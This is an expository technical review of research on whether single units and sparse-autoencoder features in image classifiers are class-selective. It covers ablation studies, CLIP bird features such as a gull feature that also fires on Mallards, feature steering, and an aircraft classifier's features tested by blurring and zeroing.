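Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks depend on their selective units. They scored each unit with the class selectivity index, borrowed from neuroscience, then ablated units one at a time by fixing their activation at zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. If the network relied mainly on selective units, ablating them should have raised the loss the most.

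Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective units did not do more damage to a network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was -0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

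The index gives low scores to units with a little information about many classes, and those units could matter. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information, which was also generally a poor predictor of damage, apart from some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They also note that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not extend to units selective for a colour or a part.

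### Several measures on the same units

The two sides had used different scores, so it wasn't clear whether they disagreed about the units. Gale and colleagues therefore computed the competing measures on the same units. They studied AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and recorded its activity on the 721,536 training images it classified correctly. Their sample contained 233 units from the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 from the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the second (fc7).

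They compared the top-class fraction and the class selectivity index with several measures that count errors:

- whether every image of a class activated the unit more than any other image did
- the share of a class that ranks above the first image from another class (recall at perfect precision), and the same with 5% of errors allowed
- the highest informedness at any threshold, meaning the hit rate minus the rate at which other images exceed the threshold
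- the hits and false alarms at that threshold.

No unit passed the first test. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-class fraction above 0.9. The correlation between these two measures across all units was just 0.38. Some of the extreme cases, with top-class fractions for the 100 strongest images, were:

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Top-class fraction |
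|---|---|---|
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The first two units respond to monarch butterflies and do extremely well on both scores, but they miss most monarchs when the threshold is strict enough to admit few or no other images. For fc7.255, at least one image of something else ranked above 92% of the monarchs, so its recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, the highest of any unit. For fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 strongest images are monarchs, but the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold finds more monarchs but also admits many more images of other things.

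Unit 3290, another monarch unit, had the highest informedness, at 0.91. Gale and colleagues report a false alarm rate above 99% for it, and of at least 96% for every unit. Their methods section defines this rate as the share of images outside the unit's class that exceed the threshold, but with an informedness of 0.91, that share can't be more than 9%. The 99% refers to the share of images above the threshold that were not monarchs. Even for that share, 99% is slightly too high, since 9% of the non-monarch images is about 65,000, and 65,000 false alarms alongside 1,241 monarchs would make 98%.

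The unit therefore exceeds its threshold on at least 91% of monarch images and stays below it on at least 91% of all other images. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the dataset, so most images above the threshold still show something else, and exceeding it is not enough to conclude that an image shows a monarch. The unit does carry a lot of information about monarchs, since its AUC against all other classes must be at least 0.91.

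We can't tell from these figures whether the unit separates monarchs from similar butterflies. ImageNet has five other butterfly classes, with up to 1,300 training images each. If there were about 65,000 false alarms, these butterflies could account for at most a tenth of them. Leaving out the images that AlexNet misclassified also removed some of the most useful evidence, because a look-alike unit and a class-selective one might respond differently to a monarch that the network mistakes for another butterfly.

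Gale and colleagues also examined 49 "bus detectors" in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Earlier work had given the units this label because the regions where they were active overlapped with buses. Gale and colleagues treated ImageNet's three bus classes as one, so a unit did not have to distinguish between types of bus. Still, no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly. One of the better units was active on 99% of the buses but also on 49% of the other images. Its mean activation was 157.6 on buses and 15.2 across all the other images.

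They also tried a popular method that generates artificial images to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Fewer than 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6 had images in which at least 80% of participants saw a common object. When participants did agree, the object often didn't match the one identified by the other measures. For one conv5 unit, participants saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

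### Why the two older scores were so high

The top-class fraction is high for the monarch units because it covers only 60 images, less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs. Across the whole class, the activation of fc6.1199 ranges from zero, for 72 of the images, to 95, the unit's maximum.

The class selectivity index uses all the images, but zeros dominate its averages. The mean activation of fc6.1199 on monarchs is 39.2, so an index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else. That mean is so low largely because the unit is at zero on nearly 600,000 images, or 83% of the total. On the non-monarch images that do activate it, the mean is about 9.5. Without any zeros, including those for monarchs, the index would be about 0.63. Much of the high score therefore reflects how rarely the unit is active, rather than how much more strongly it responds to monarchs than to other images that activate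 it.

A unit's second-best class can also score almost as high as its best. Unit fc7.0 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly, at 14%.

Gale and colleagues prefer hit rates, false alarms and informedness because these measures account for misses and false alarms over the whole dataset. They admit that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but they think 8% recall at perfect precision is too low. Their objection seems right if the claim is that the unit detects monarchs, but it is weaker if the claim is that the network uses the unit to recognise them.

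### Units that help without detecting the object

Morcos and colleagues had measured damage averaged over all classes, which can hide a unit's importance to one of them. If a unit matters to only one of 365 equally common scenes, removing it can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.27 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured accuracy class by class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a scene network, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

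The worst result among 365 classes will always look somewhat bad, so they also removed random directions in the activation space for comparison. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real units. Selectivity was also informative about damage to single classes. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to its worst-hit class, and a simple classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class identified the worst-hit one 38% of the time.

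The drop in accuracy when a selective unit is removed is good evidence that the unit is useful, but it doesn't establish that the unit is selective for one class. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered its accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In an ImageNet network, removing a unit for trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except such signs. The unit behaves like a shared-trait unit, but anyone who looked only at the drop in ambulance accuracy might have called it an ambulance unit.

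*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example of a class that depends on units responding to other things. In a VGG-16 scene classifier, the four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, which fell to 64.0% without those four units and to 53.5% without the 20 most important, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none.

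Bau and colleagues also argue that a unit can work as a detector on its own. A threshold on their airplane unit separated ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the accuracy on planes and the accuracy on everything else. Only two of the 1,000 classes are planes, so if the error rate were 14.4% for both planes and other images, about 1% of the images above the threshold would show planes. Bau and colleagues could therefore call this unit a good detector and Gale and colleagues could call it a poor one, even if they agreed on all its activations. Because the test pools airliners with warplanes, it doesn't measure whether the unit distinguishes the two.

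### Selectivity as a leftover from training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that if several units do the same job, ablating one may have little effect even though the job is essential. Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises a high class selectivity index. In a network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity reduced the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, even at the weakest setting they tried.

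In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to explain why networks learn so many selective units if they can do without them. They followed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in four blocks, through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell over the next few in every block except the last. Removing selective units from those earlier blocks did more damage in this early phase than later, although the pattern was less clear in one of them. Throughout training, removing random units from these blocks did more damage than removing selective ones. In the last block, which is closest to the output, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training.

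When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity in the earlier blocks from the start of training, final accuracy fell significantly, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass through the data. They conclude that selective units in these blocks are largely left over from a period when the network needed them. They tested this mainly on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, so it may not hold for other kinds of network. The finding suggests that a unit's usefulness depends on when one measures it, as well as on the class and the layer.

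### When most of the values are zero

Several of these problems don't depend on how often a unit fires, so they apply to SAE features as well. Sixty images are still a small part of a class, and a feature with a high index for one class can have an equally high index for another. Average accuracy can still hide damage to a single class. Redundancy may be worse, because an SAE usually has many more features than the layer has units, and several of them may respond to the same class.

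Other results need retesting because an SAE feature is zero on most images. The class selectivity index is the most obvious case, since zeros on 83% of images raised the monarch unit's index from about 0.63 to 0.92. If a feature fires with equal strength on 10% of herring gull images and 1% of all other images, its index is 0.82, even though it misses nine out of ten herring gull images and its AUC is only 0.545.

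False alarms might be less of a problem for SAE features than for units. The bus units in the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet were active on 72% to 97% of the pictures without a bus. A feature that fires on one image in a thousand can't produce nearly as many false alarms, and it could in principle match a single ImageNet class almost exactly. Gale and colleagues found no object detectors among the units, but an SAE might still find some in the same layers.

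Misses are harder to correct. If a unit responds weakly to some members of a class, lowering the threshold will include them but also cause more false alarms. But when an SAE feature misses a herring gull, its value is zero, the same as for a crow, so no threshold can separate the two.

The ablation results don't transfer directly either. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on images where it was already zero, so its average effect over a dataset can be tiny even if the network relies on it heavily where it fires. The damage has to be measured on the classes that activate the feature. The work of Ranadive and colleagues also implies that a feature could separate one gull species perfectly from its look-alikes and still have little effect on the network's answer. This could happen because people usually train an SAE on a finished network, and it reconstructs whatever activity is there,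 including any that the network needed only early in training.

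## Two bird features in CLIP: gulls and throat patterns

Chatzoudis and colleagues, who ran the CLIP steering experiments described earlier, also counted how often two of their SAE features fire on individual bird species. The counts don't fit well with either of the paper's descriptions, which call feature 511 class-specific and feature 3067 an attribute that unrelated species share.

Their TopK SAE has 3,072 features. They trained it on the training half of CUB-200, which contains about 6,000 photographs, all of birds. Its input is the CLS token, a single vector that CLIP uses to summarise a whole picture. Each feature therefore has one value per photograph, and that value doesn't show which part of the picture caused it.

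| Feature | Species | Photographs on which it fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 511 | Western Gull | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| 511 | Glaucous-winged Gull | 28 of 29 | 97% |
| 511 | California Gull | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| 511 | Mallard | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| 3067 | Ringed Kingfisher | 18 of 30 | 60% |

### Feature 511 can't tell three gulls apart

The rates for the three gulls are almost the same. If all firings were equally strong, the AUC would be 0.50 for Western against Glaucous-winged Gulls and 0.53 for Western against California Gulls. With about 30 photographs per species, the difference between Western and California Gulls could easily be due to chance.

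Chatzoudis and colleagues list the ten species on which the feature fires most. These species account for 244 firings, of which 29, or 12%, are on Western Gulls. An even spread over the ten species would give each 10%. These calculations are not in the paper, and they cover only ten of CUB's 200 species. Firings on the other 190 could only lower the Western Gull share, so the feature's class purity is at most 12%.

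Counts don't show how strongly a feature fires, so feature 511 could respond much more strongly to one species than to the others. The top images make this unlikely, because they include Western, California, Herring and Slaty-backed Gulls. The Slaty-backed Gull isn't among the ten listed species, perhaps because the list ranks species by number of firings and not by rate. A species with fewer photographs could be left off the list even if the feature fired on all of them.

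So feature 511 is a look-alike feature among gulls. Chatzoudis and colleagues described it in an earlier version of the paper as a concept spanning several related categories, which fits the evidence better than "class-specific".

### What the Mallards rule out

"Gull" isn't quite right either, since feature 511 fires on 23 of 30 Mallards, which are ducks and belong to a different order from gulls. Someone who grouped the classes by taxonomy and computed the within-group AUC only among gulls would never have compared gulls with Mallards. They would have found that the feature doesn't separate the gulls from one another and might have labelled it a gull feature.

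The Mallards suggest that feature 511 follows appearance rather than ancestry, but it's less clear which part of the appearance matters. Chatzoudis and colleagues propose grey upperparts and white underparts. This describes the gulls well but the Mallard badly, since the male has a green head and a brown breast and the female is mottled brown all over.

The feature may also respond to the setting, since people often photograph both gulls and Mallards on or beside water, and the CLS token summarises the background as well as the bird. Or it may respond to the outline of a heavy bird floating or standing side-on. The counts fit all of these explanations, but other species in CUB could help separate them. The White-breasted Nuthatch is a small woodland bird that is blue-grey above and white below, so a feature for those colours should fire on it. A feature for birds on water should fire on grebes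 and pelicans, whatever their colour, and less on Mallards standing on grass.

### Feature 3067 and the kingfishers

Chatzoudis and colleagues associate feature 3067 with a white throat and black eyes. It fires on 18 of 30 Ringed Kingfishers and less often on the other listed birds, including a cormorant. They conclude that it captures a broad attribute found in unrelated species.

However, four of the five species with the most firings are kingfishers, and only five of CUB's 200 species are kingfishers. The feature is evidently connected to kingfishers, either through their throats or something else they share, such as a heavy bill or a perch above water. White throats alone can't explain this, because many other birds in the dataset have them.

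The listed species have 65 firings in total if the cormorant row, which appears twice, is counted once. The Ringed Kingfisher has 18 of them, or 28%. If the second cormorant row was meant for a different species, that share would be lower. Like the 12% for feature 511, the 28% isn't in the paper and is only an upper limit. Still, among the listed species, the top class accounts for a larger share of firings for the feature the paper presents as cross-class than for the one it presents as class-specific.

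Feature 3067 also misses 12 of the 30 Ringed Kingfishers. The throat may be hidden in some of those images, or the feature's value may have been positive but too low to be kept by TopK. Either way, it can't be a reliable detector of Ringed Kingfishers. It could be a weak look-alike feature for kingfishers or a shared-trait feature for something most kingfishers have. To find out which, one could remove all kingfishers from the dataset and check whether the feature still fires more often on white-throated birds than on others. The White-throated Sparrow would be a good test because it has a white throat but otherwise looks nothing like a kingfisher.

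### What concept coverage adds

The descriptions of plumage are based on concept coverage, which Chatzoudis and colleagues define as how consistently a concept appears across a feature's top-activating images. CUB suits this measure because its photographs already have labels for attributes such as throat colour and eye colour. For example, if nine of the ten images that activate a feature most strongly have the label "white throat", the feature has 90% coverage for that attribute. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) uses the term differently, for whether a model's set of concepts includes the ones people want.

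Concept coverage can suggest a shared trait that species labels would miss. A feature that fires on white-throated birds from twenty families would have low purity and high entropy, so from these scores alone it would seem to respond to nothing in particular. High coverage for "white throat" would suggest that it responds to that trait.

Coverage is harder to interpret when the attribute is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of all bird photographs have the label "black eyes" and 20% have the label "white throat", and that a feature's top images have 90% coverage for both. Dividing the coverage by the share in the whole dataset gives

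$$\frac{0.90}{0.80} = 1.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.90}{0.20} = 4.5$$

White throats are 4.5 times as common among the top images as elsewhere. Black eyes are hardly more common there, so we can learn very little about the feature from them.

Even a high ratio can't show whether a feature responds to a trait or to a group whose members all have that trait. Adult Western, California and Herring Gulls are all grey above and white below, so any feature that fires on these gulls will have high coverage for both colours, even if it responds to their shape. Like any measure based on top images, coverage is useful for forming hypotheses about feature 511, but the Mallards show up only in the counts by species.

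### Why a feature of this SAE is likely to be broad

The SAE's settings limit how many features can fire on only one species. For one version of CLIP, Chatzoudis and colleagues let 64 of the 3,072 features fire on each image. If every image uses all 64, the average feature fires on one image in 48, or about 120 photographs in either half of CUB. Each species has only about 30 photographs in each half, so the average feature must fire on at least four species, although individual features can be much narrower. For the other version of CLIP, they allowed 256 features per image, which raises the average to about 490 photographs.

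By this standard, 244 firings on gulls, Mallards and a few other species is not unusual. The limit on how many features can fire per image may also affect what the features represent. The forum post *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP* reports that SAEs with fewer active features per image tended to learn generic features for a subject, while those with more split the subject into finer ones. Those SAEs processed general photographs, so it's uncertain whether feature 511 would split into separate gull features if more features could fire.

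The training objective matters as well. Two further experiments by Chatzoudis and colleagues bear on the gap between reconstruction and classification.

In one experiment, they trained a single SAE on CUB together with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two much larger sets of everyday images. CUB made up only about 4% of the training images. They measured reconstruction error by dividing the squared error by the total variation of the vectors around their average, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The shared SAE scored 0.22 on CIFAR-100 but 1.93 on CUB, which means that using one average vector for all birds would have been more accurate. Steering with its features lowered CLIP's accuracy on CUB from 51.76% to 48.81%, whereas steering with the SAE trained only on birds had raised it slightly.

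In the other, they added a term to the SAE's loss that used class labels to pull each image's feature values towards the average for its class. On CIFAR-100, increasing the weight of this term from 0.1 to 2 raised accuracy from 68.80% to 70.76% but worsened the reconstruction score from 0.34 to 0.57. This is fairly direct evidence that the two goals compete. On CUB, however, the term improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point over ordinary steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that classes with many features in common need more than one average per class to guide the training.

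### Selecting features by comparing neighbours

The basic steering method doesn't choose among the active features. It multiplies all of their values by a factor $\gamma$, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. Because the decoder is linear, the offset cancels, and the steering vector is

$$v = (\gamma - 1)\, W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x)$$

The method adds $\lambda v$ to the CLIP vector and rescales the result to the original length. The best settings on CIFAR-100 were $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2.1$, which add 1.05 times the combined contribution of the active features, roughly doubling it. For a picture of a Western Gull, this strengthens feature 511 along with the other active features. That might help CLIP rule out sparrows, but it should do very little to separate the Western Gull from the Glaucous-winged Gull.

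The second version tries to find the features that distinguish an image from its look-alikes. Given a test image, the query, it works as follows:

1. DINOv2 finds the 50 most similar images in the training set.
2. CLIP guesses a label for each of them.
3. The method divides these neighbours into a positive group, which shares one label, and a negative group, which contains the rest.
4. It averages the feature values in each group and subtracts the negative average from the positive one.

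The paper defines the positive group in two slightly different ways. In one passage, it consists of the neighbours that have the same guessed label as the query, and in another, of those that have the most frequent label among the neighbours. With either definition, the steering vector is

$$v = (\gamma - 1)\, W_{\text{dec}} \left( \bar f^{+} - \bar f^{-} \right)$$

where $\bar f^{+}$ and $\bar f^{-}$ are the average feature values of the positive and negative groups. A feature that is equally active in both groups cancels out. One that is more active in the negative group gets a negative weight, so the method suppresses it.

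This resembles the within-group comparison, because an image's nearest neighbours are mostly things that look like it. Suppose the positive neighbours are Western Gulls, all firings have a value of 1, and the firing rates match the table above. The difference for feature 511 is then about 0.001 if the negative neighbours are all Glaucous-winged Gulls, 0.07 if they are California Gulls, and 0.20 if they are Mallards. A feature that fired on 90% of Western Gulls and 5% of the other gulls would get 0.85. The contrast therefore gives almost no weight to feature 511 when the negative neighbours are other gulls, but some weight when they are ducks.

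### How much the labels contribute

The table shows the accuracy of two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The "guessed labels" column uses CLIP's guesses for the neighbours' labels, which Chatzoudis and colleagues call pseudo-labels. The last column uses the true labels.

| Dataset and model | No steering | All active features, no labels | Contrast, guessed labels | Contrast, true labels |
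|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, ViT-B/32 | 51.76% | 52.69% | 52.81% | 58.84% |
| CUB-200, ViT-B/16 | 55.06% | 56.14% | 57.02% | 61.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07% | 64.52% | 77.11% | 81.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96% | 68.08% | 79.14% | 85.40% |

The guessed labels give 71% to 77% of the improvement from true labels on CIFAR-100, but only 15% to 29% on CUB. One likely reason is that CLIP confuses the same bird species that the method needs to separate. If CLIP labels many Western Gulls as California Gulls, those images end up in the wrong group, and the subtraction can strengthen features that lead to the same mistake.

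The two datasets also differ in the number of training images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500, so all 50 neighbours could belong to the query's class. CUB has about 30, so at least 20 of the 50 neighbours must show another species. When Chatzoudis and colleagues increased the number of neighbours from 10 to 100, accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved, with little further gain beyond 50, but accuracy on CUB stayed flat or fell slightly.

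The method also draws on knowledge from a second model, DINOv2, which chooses the neighbours, so not all of the gain comes from selecting SAE features. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried the same contrast without an SAE, by subtracting the average CLIP vectors of the two groups. With guessed labels on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.22% and 78.97%, almost the same as with the SAE. On CUB it was 47.89% and 53.95%, lower than CLIP without steering. The SAE therefore seems to limit the damage from wrong labels on CUB, but it isn't needed for the gain on CIFAR-100.

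The result with true labels is an upper bound on what this method could achieve if the grouping had no label errors. Another procedure using the SAE's features might exceed it. A user who had true labels for the neighbours would no longer be classifying without labelled examples, and could give the query the most common label among them. If the positive group consists of neighbours that share the query's true label, the method also receives part of the answer.

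Chatzoudis and colleagues got much higher accuracy by using true labels differently. For each class, they averaged the features of the ten images that CLIP classified most confidently, then steered every test image with the average for its true class. This raised accuracy to 91.04% on CUB and 97.5% on CIFAR-100. They take this as confirmation that the SAE contains directions that discriminate between classes. But the true label determined which direction each image received, so high accuracy is much less surprising than it would be for a classifier that had to predict the label.

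Such a direction also combines many features, and a combination can separate species even if no single feature does. Feature 511 fires on gulls of several species, and a feature for dark backs might also fire on crows and blackbirds, but together they would favour a dark-backed gull such as the Western or Slaty-backed. Similar classes can have nearly the same combination. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between the directions for two classes was 0.23, where 1 means they point the same way. The similarity was 0.91 for beetles and cockroaches and 0.84 for dolphins and sharks.

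## Eight aircraft features and what removing them does

Counting how often a feature fires on each class shows which classes it responds to, but not whether the model uses it to tell those classes apart. Sharma examined both questions for eight features of an aircraft classifier, testing their influence by blurring part of the photograph and, separately, by setting the feature to zero. The two tests gave different results about which features matter.

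### The classifier and its features

The classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Sharma cropped the FGVC-Aircraft photographs to the aircraft, removing much of the background, and trained the network further to recognise the 70 families. The network's last feature stage outputs 768 numbers for each patch in a 7 by 7 grid over the photograph. The SAE turns those 768 numbers into 8,192 features, and its reconstructions account for 99.78% of the variance in the test activations.

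Sharma collected the 50 test patches where each feature had its highest values and ranked the features by their average over those patches. From the top 100, he chose eight that were easy to interpret and covered different parts of an aircraft.

| Feature | What most of the top patches show | Commonest family | Top-class fraction | Scaled entropy | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
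| 1420 | Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330 | 0.36 | 0.461 | 7.1 |
| 6392 | Windows of commercial airliners | Boeing 737 | 0.78 | 0.207 | 2.4 |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 0.78 | 0.171 | 2.1 |
| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 0.90 | 0.092 | 1.5 |
| 3822 | Struts between a biplane's wings | DH-82 | 0.98 | 0.023 | 1.1 |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear | Boeing 737 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
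| 2817 | Rear landing gear strut, parts of the fuselage | Dash 8 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| 3892 | Wing and the area around the engines | Boeing 747 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.0 |

The last column, the effective number of families, is calculated from the published entropies and is not in the paper. Feature 3822 has 49 patches from one family and one from another, so its entropy is 0.141 bits. Dividing this by 6.13 bits, the maximum for 70 families, gives the published 0.023. Multiplying the other features' published values by 6.13 gives their entropy in bits, which is then converted to the effective number of families.

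### What 50 patches from one family leave open

Features 2545, 2817 and 3892 look class-selective because all their top patches come from a single family. But families with more variants have more photographs, because Maji and colleagues collected 100 of each variant. The 737 has eight variants, the 747 has four, the Dash 8, A330 and Gulfstream have two each, and the DHC-1 and DH-82 have one each. Sharma's test set has a tenth of these photographs: about 80 of the 737, 40 of the 747, 20 of the Dash 8 and 10 of the DH-82.

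A random draw of 50 test patches would include about four from the 737 and one from the Dash 8, so a fraction of 1.00 is more surprising for the Dash 8. The 737 family's size could also make it the most common family for a feature that responds to airliners in general. The 737 makes up 8 of the 35 Boeing and Airbus airliner variants, so a feature that responded equally to all their windows would have a top-class fraction of about 0.23. Feature 6392's fraction is 0.78, so the 737's size explains only part of it.

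The 50 patches may also come from only a few photographs. Some of feature 3822's top patches must share a photograph, because 49 of them come from about ten pictures of the DH-82. The dataset's original split would have provided 33 or 34 test photographs of each variant.

Also, 50 patches are only 1.3% of the 3,920 in the 80 test photographs of the 737. Feature 2545 could have a fraction of 1.00 even if it fired almost as strongly on the landing gear of every Airbus A320, or didn't fire on most 737s.

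The A320 is an obvious comparison because it is also a twin-engined, single-aisle jet, and Maji and colleagues found that their classifier confused Boeing and Airbus more than any other pair of manufacturers. One could take the highest of the 49 values as the feature's value for each photograph and compute the within-group AUC for the 737 against the A320 and similar jets. This would need no new training or labels.

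Even that comparison wouldn't show whether feature 3822 responds to the DH-82 or to wing struts. The DH-82 is the only biplane among the 100 variants, so both kinds of feature would fire on the same photographs. Telling them apart would require pictures of other biplanes.

### Blurring tests the region

In the first of the two tests, Sharma blurred the patch where the feature was most active, or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and ran the classifier again. For comparison, he blurred a randomly chosen patch or block in the same photograph. Blurring only the most active patch changed just 1.5% of the predictions. The table shows the results for the blocks. The classification margin is the score of the correct family minus the highest score among the other families.

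| Feature | Predictions changed, target block | Predictions changed, random block | Drop in margin, target block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 (flap fairings) | 54% | 6% | 6.294 |
| 6392 (airliner windows) | 12% | 6% | 4.009 |
| 1589 (warplane cockpits) | 38% | 10% | 4.795 |
| 3807 (business jet windows) | 16% | 6% | 5.088 |
| 3822 (biplane struts) | 6% | 2% | 3.371 |
| 2545 (737 landing gear) | 4% | 2% | 5.693 |
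| 2817 (Dash 8 landing gear) | 24% | 2% | 5.401 |
| 3892 (747 wing and engines) | 22% | 2% | 4.622 |

The share of changed predictions, which was highest for the flap fairing feature and lowest for the 737 feature, does not measure how much a feature helps to identify a family. A block of nine patches covers 18% of the picture, and blurring it also removes evidence that other features carry. For example, the A330 and A340 have very similar fuselages and wings, but the A330 has two engines and the A340 has four. Blurring the area around a flap fairing could easily hide an engine, and the classifier might then mistake one aircraft for the other even if it made no use of feature 1420.

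The share of changed predictions also depends on how certain the classifier was to begin with. Blurring lowered the margin by similar amounts for features 1420 and 2545, but it changed 27 of 50 predictions for 1420 and only two for 2545. The 737 photographs must have started with larger margins. That may be because the 737 has more training photographs than any other family, which is unrelated to the feature.

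The random blocks are a rather lenient control. Even after cropping, some of the 49 patches will show only sky or runway, whereas the target block almost always shows part of the aircraft, so blurring any piece of the aircraft might do more damage than blurring a random block. A stricter control would blur an equally large part of the same aircraft where the feature is inactive.

The blurred patch may also not be what makes the feature fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced the activity of CLIP features back to the input. One feature peaked on a patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it to fire. At layer 22, about 14% of the features inspected were most active on patches that did not match the evidence driving them. ConvNeXt does not mix information from the whole image the way CLIP's attention layers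 do, but each of its patch vectors still draws on its surroundings. In Sharma's study, blurring the top patch lowered the feature's value there by 0.310 on average, and blurring the whole block lowered it by 1.578. For the business jet windows, blurring the single patch produced only 8% of the drop that blurring the block did.

### Zeroing tests the feature

The second test leaves the photograph alone. Sharma encoded the patch vectors with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and passed it to the rest of the classifier. This resembles the earlier experiments that switched off network units, but an SAE adds a complication, because its reconstruction is never perfect. Sharma therefore measured every drop from the classifier's output on the ordinary reconstruction, with all features intact. Stevens and colleagues deal with the same problem by adding the reconstruction error back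 after the edit. In both cases, the edit changes the patch vector by

$$-z_k d_k$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's value and $d_k$ its direction in the decoder. Everything that the other features contribute stays in place.

Zeroing a feature at its most active patch lowered the margin by an average of 0.007. Zeroing it at all 49 patches lowered the margin by 0.113 and changed no predictions for any of the eight features. Blurring the block lowered the margin by 4.909.

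Comparing the effect of zeroing one patch with that of zeroing all 49 also gives a rough estimate of how many patches each feature fires on. After this layer, the network averages the 49 vectors and classifies the average, so the effect of zeroing should be roughly proportional to the sum of the feature's values at the zeroed positions. For the 747 feature, zeroing all positions lowered the correct family's score about 24 times as much as zeroing the top one (0.237 against 0.010). Since no position has a higher value than the top one, the feature presumably fires on 20 or more of the 49 patches in a typical photograph. For the 737 feature, the same calculation gives about a dozen patches, so "rear landing gear" may describe where it is strongest but can't describe everywhere it fires.

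The control was again to zero random features, which had almost no effect. This comparison is weak because a feature picked at random from 8,192 is probably already inactive on the photograph. A better control would be a feature that is active on the same photograph with a similar total value.

### What happens to the strongest rival

Sharma defines the classification margin for an image $x$ of family $y$ as

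$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the logit for family $c$, the classifier's raw score before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another family wins.

A logit on its own is a poor measure of discrimination. If a feature adds 2 to the logits of every airliner, zeroing it lowers the logit of the 737 by 2 but leaves the 737 exactly as far ahead of the A320 as before. The margin registers only the difference. If the strongest rival $r$ stays the same, the drop in margin from zeroing feature $k$ is approximately

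$$\Delta m \approx \bar z_k \,(u_y - u_r) \cdot d_k$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the feature's average value over the 49 patches and $u_c$ contains the classifier's weights for family $c$. The formula is approximate because the network rescales the averaged vector before applying these weights. A feature can be very active and still have no effect on the margin, provided the classifier treats it as equally good evidence for both families.

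Probabilities have a different drawback. When a family is already far ahead, its probability is close to 1 and hardly changes. With a single rival and a margin of 10, reducing the margin by 0.35 lowers the probability by only about 0.00002. This is why Sharma's probabilities fell by at most 0.003, even though some margins changed noticeably.

The drop in margin minus the drop in the correct family's logit shows how the strongest rival's logit changed. The last column lists these differences, which are not in the paper.

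| Feature zeroed at all patches | Drop in correct family's logit | Drop in margin | Change in strongest rival's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 (flap fairings) | 0.012 | 0.000 | -0.012 |
| 6392 (airliner windows) | 0.074 | 0.016 | -0.058 |
| 1589 (warplane cockpits) | 0.081 | 0.033 | -0.048 |
| 3807 (business jet windows) | 0.038 | 0.043 | +0.005 |
| 3822 (biplane struts) | 0.121 | 0.186 | +0.065 |
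| 2545 (737 landing gear) | 0.073 | 0.114 | +0.041 |
| 2817 (Dash 8 landing gear) | 0.151 | 0.160 | +0.009 |
| 3892 (747 wing and engines) | 0.237 | 0.352 | +0.115 |

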